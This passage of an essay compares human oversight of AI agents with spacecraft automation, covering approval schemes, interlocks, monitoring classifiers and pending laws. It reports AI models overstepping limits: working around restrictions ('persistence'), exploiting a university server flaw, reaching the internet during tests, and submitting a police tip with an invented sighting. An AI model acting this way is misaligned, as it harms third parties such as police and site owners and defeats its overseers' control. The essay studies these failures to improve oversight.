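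| Approver | Works alone most of the time | The agent gets stuck or reaches a listed risk | Careless approval, or a risk nobody listed |
| Observer | Works alone | Nothing, though the user can watch | The user sees the harm afterwards |

Papers differ on when an agent needs human approval. In *Defining AI Agents*, the agent needs the approver only when it meets an obstacle it cannot overcome. In *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents by risk, the agent seeks approval in specified risky situations. The difference matters because a harmful action may be easy. An agent that asks only when it is stuck would not ask before deleting a database if it had the password.

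Feng and colleagues include both triggers but leave open how to keep approvals from becoming meaningless and how to detect consequential actions that the user did not specify beforehand. In Anthropic's August experiment, testers approved most of the dangerous commands, which suggests that the first problem is serious.

*An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) separates the authority to carry out a task, break it into parts, start it, and change how people and AI work together. An agent can have a different level of authority for each task. The authority to change how people and AI work together needs the most protection, because an agent that can edit its own permissions can remove every other requirement for a human decision.

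All these scales describe who decides, but not whether that person understands the decision. For example, two users may both be "approvers" even though one wrote the project and the other has never opened it. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, make a similar criticism of levels of autonomy in general.

### Approval for irreversible and outward-facing actions

A designer can instead require human approval only for actions that are irreversible or outward-facing, meaning that they affect people or systems outside the user's own. Sending an email is usually both. The override model supports this rule because a wrong refusal does little harm, while a wrong approval may be impossible to undo.

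The rule also makes the number of decisions more manageable. Suppose an organisation runs 10,000 agent sessions a day with 40 actions each. At eight seconds per action, people would need about 890 hours a day to review everything. If only 0.8% of the actions needed approval, the share that appeared irreversible in Anthropic's February sample, people would make 3,200 decisions a day in about seven hours. A single reviewer would probably still tire, but users who reviewed only their own agent's actions would rarely have to make a decision.

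These actions are hard to recognise in time. A search box and a police tip line are both web forms, and an agent may operate them in the same way. Asking the user about every form would produce many pointless questions, but if the software never asks, the agent could submit a police tip without a human decision. It would be better to ask when the agent is about to submit a message or record that another person might act on, but the software would have to interpret the page to recognise these cases.

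Some harmful actions are reversible and not obviously outward-facing. An agent can read data it has no right to see without changing anything on the server. Several small steps can also cause harm together, even if a person could reverse each one.

### Actions that are always refused

People can also make the decision in advance by forbidding certain actions. Such a rule, called an interlock, needs no attention from the user at the time. But as Manheim and Homewood point out, limits can replace a human supervisor only if designers have described the system and every situation in which the limits must apply. Engineers can do that for a car's fuel injection but not for the whole web, so a list of forbidden actions will have gaps.

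It also matters whether software enforces the rule or the agent is only told to follow it. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that in one of Anthropic's tests, a model submitted forms on a government website instead of stopping before submission.

Enforcement works better if a block also ends the task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects a model aggressively probing or trying to escape a test environment, or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent look for another way after a block. If a check stops 90% of harmful attempts and an agent makes three independent ones, the chance that none succeeds is 73%. If the first block ends the task, that chance is 90%.

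When a block ends the task, a mistaken one stops useful work. This is tolerable in a test, where someone can run the task again, but users may switch off a check that repeatedly stops their work.

### Agents that stop and ask

An agent that asks the user when it is unsure can ask in plain language and spare the user many unnecessary questions. The agent itself decides when to ask, so this approach fails when its judgement is wrong.

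Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. Anthropic's partner had built the tests, and the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration connected them to the internet. Anthropic found that Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that its surroundings were real, and an agent that does this will not report doubts about the simulation to its operators.

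Another weakness is that an agent may not ask for a human decision when it meets a restriction, which is when it should. Anthropic called most of the unintended actions it disclosed in October "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it could not complete a task, instead of stopping. A scheme that relies on the agent to ask therefore also needs a separate control that blocks the action if it doesn't.

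### The false police tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) groups Claude's unintended actions into four categories: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form, reaching data that required a token or a fee, and getting around limits on its web tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact.

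Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic: Claude Sent Philadelphia Police False Murder Tip* (2026) explains that Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages. Anthropic's instructions ruled out logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving personal data and making destructive submissions, but they did not rule out submitting forms in general. On July 18 the model reached a page about an unsolved homicide and wrote in a police tip form that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" nearby, although the page contained no description of the perpetrator.

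Anthropic found the submission on September 28 and told the police on October 7 or 8, depending on the account. The police then found that the tip had been marked as spam and never reached investigators, and called the two-month delay "unacceptable".

| Form of authority | Would it have stopped the tip? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | Possibly | A reviewer would have seen the text, but among many routine steps |
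| Approval of irreversible actions | Uncertain | The software might have treated the form as routine |
| Approval of outward-facing actions | Probably | The form sent a statement to the police |
| The list of forbidden actions | No | It did not cover forms |
| The agent stopping to ask | Probably not | Nothing blocked it, and it was doing its assigned task |
| A person watching, able to interrupt | Probably not | Submitting a form takes an instant |
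| Review afterwards | No | The tip had already gone |

Requiring approval before outward-facing actions is the best of these options because a reviewer would have needed no technical knowledge to realise that an AI model had not seen anyone near a murder scene. The approval request would have had to show the text and where it was going, since a reviewer asked only to approve a click on a "submit" button might well have agreed.

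But this was an automated test with no user who wanted the task done, so Anthropic would have had to provide a reviewer. A single decision before the test began would have taken less work. Someone could have asked whether a model practising invented tasks needed to submit anything to a live website, and given it copies of the pages instead. Anthropic has since moved some of its public evaluations offline. It has also switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring works reliably.

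Reviewing the records afterwards could not have prevented the tip, but it could have shortened the delay in finding it. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) describes a review that began in July with cybersecurity tests and looked first for the most serious incidents. Reviewers probably took so long to find the tip because they were looking elsewhere, not because it was hard to recognise.

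They had to choose because there were so many records. In the search it reported in September, Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, and the first stage flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review. A person spending one minute on each flagged transcript would need about 153,000 hours, or 77 years of full-time work. An earlier, much smaller search had missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth security incident, from January.

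Anthropic told the police about the false tip nine or ten days after it was found. Anthropic said it did so as soon as its technical review was complete, and volume does not explain the delay. An immediate warning would have been better, even with details missing, because investigators might have been using the tip.

Anthropic's new blocking tools stopped all the described cases in tests. This is weak evidence about future cases, because the company already knew what the tested cases looked like. Rijo also notes that the October report does not give the number of incidents or the share of runs in which they occurred, so outsiders cannot use it to estimate p, the chance that an action is harmful.

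### What laws and proposals require

Manheim and Homewood distinguish control from oversight. Control prevents failures before or while the system runs, while oversight includes detecting failures, repairing them and giving companies reasons to avoid them. They argue that having a human in the loop does not by itself show that supervision works. The person must understand the system, notice a failure and be able to act before it causes harm. These conditions are a good test of whether people can use the power a law gives them.

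The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring human decisions. Article 14 applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that companies use to select job applicants. Designers of these systems must enable supervisors to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Supervisors must also be able to override the output and stop the system safely. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign its supervision to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

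These articles cover many of the weaknesses Bainbridge described, but they set no minimum time for a decision and no limit on how many decisions one person may face. A company could train its supervisors well and then ask them for a decision every eight seconds. Regulators might decide that this isn't effective oversight, but the text leaves that to interpretation. Manheim and Homewood object that the Act gives no evidence for its assumption that human oversight is effective.

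The duties are also not yet in force. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027, for systems with listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products. Article 14 would usually not cover a general coding or browsing agent unless someone used it for a high-risk purpose.

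On November 30, 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, sets out four guardrails, the first of which is that AI does what people want, "and we can tell when it is going wrong and step in". This would require people to be able to detect problems as well as intervene, but it does not specify who must be able to detect them or how quickly. The government's AI Security Institute is to publish details of proposed standards before the next G20 meeting.

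The British call was mainly about AI development, not individual actions by agents. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces part of a letter in which the institute warned that companies were using AI to build their next models. The institute also found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work for more powerful systems, according to *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026). If the methods are that uncertain, a promise to keep humans in control needs evidence that humans can stay in control.

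The October disclosures prompted the White House to direct AI companies to secure their systems, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Three major proposals were pending in Congress in early December. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models.

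| Proposal | What distinguishes it | What it would mean for a person supervising an agent |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standards | No clear new power |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before an advanced model's release | An official decides about the model, not its later actions |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability for models' unintended actions against third parties | Companies gain a reason to prevent harm |

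All three focus on companies and their models. This makes sense for risks that no user could control, but a regulator who approves a model cannot decide whether it should send a particular form. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule comes closest to covering the Philadelphia case because the police were a third party. It would make Anthropic pay for some bad choices, but it would not specify which actions the company should submit for approval.

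### How agents differ from spacecraft automation

Spacecraft engineers had several advantages over the designers of AI agents.

| | Spacecraft automation | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | A defined and tested range | Almost any website, file or request |
| People in charge | Trained crews and controllers | Anyone who uses the product |
| Human decisions | Few, mostly planned | Potentially many in every session |
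| After a block | Waits or follows a programmed response | May look for another way |
| Who can be harmed | Mainly the crew and the vehicle | Often people who never chose to use the agent |

A supervisor has a reason to intervene when a system leaves the range of conditions it was tested in. Crews could send the ATV cargo ship away when it left its approach corridor. Manheim and Homewood give a similar example from aviation, where automatic flight guidance has specified altitudes, speeds and weather conditions. An agent that browses randomly selected webpages has no such range. Designers can create one by confining an agent to a project folder or a closed test network, but Anthropic's security incidents happened because testers were wrong about where such a boundary was.

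Shatalov could rehearse one docking 800 times. Users know what they asked an agent to do, but nobody can prepare them that thoroughly for every task they might give it, so the product has to make the danger clear when it prompts them for a decision.

AI agents may also try to get around a block. The Crew Dragon with the faulty hook sensor stayed where it was until people sent an override. Bot Mutiny reports that when Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a university's online tool, it exploited a flaw in the university's server and ran commands there. An agent's interlock therefore has to be placed where the agent cannot change or bypass it, much as the ATV's ABORT command used separate hardware and software.

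The last difference makes approval a weaker safeguard. Astronauts who approve a docking share its risks, so they have a strong reason to be careful, whereas a user who lets an agent send a message may lose nothing if it harms the recipient. Even an attentive user cannot reliably protect people whose interests they do not know, which is a reason to use fixed limits and liability as well as approval prompts.

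### Whether the comparison misleads

A critic could argue that these differences make spaceflight the wrong guide altogether. Autopilots mostly fail because a part breaks, a sensor drifts or a programmer made an error, and engineers can list many of those failures and rehearse them. An agent can misunderstand its instructions, give a convincing reason for a bad action and try again after a refusal. The critic would look instead to computer security, where designers assume that a program may do anything its permissions allow, so they give it as few permissions as possible. Spaceflight terms could even be dangerous, because a company that says its users can "override" an agent may give the impression that a trained pilot is at the controls when the user is busy with something else.

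The critic is right about the machines and the value of narrow permissions. The calculations for spacecraft don't apply to AI agents either. The override model treats each failure as a single event, so a designer who applies it to an agent must count repeated attempts.

But much of the spaceflight record is evidence about people. Tsibliev had the authority to stop the Progress but no reliable measurement of its speed. The Soyuz 8 crew lost their chance while they waited for permission, and Alsbury moved a lever that nothing in the cockpit prevented him from moving. People can lack information, time or protection from their own mistakes whatever machine they supervise, including an AI agent. Computer security can limit what an agent can do, but someone still has to decide whether a permitted action is the one the user wanted. The history of spaceflight helps us work out what that person needs.
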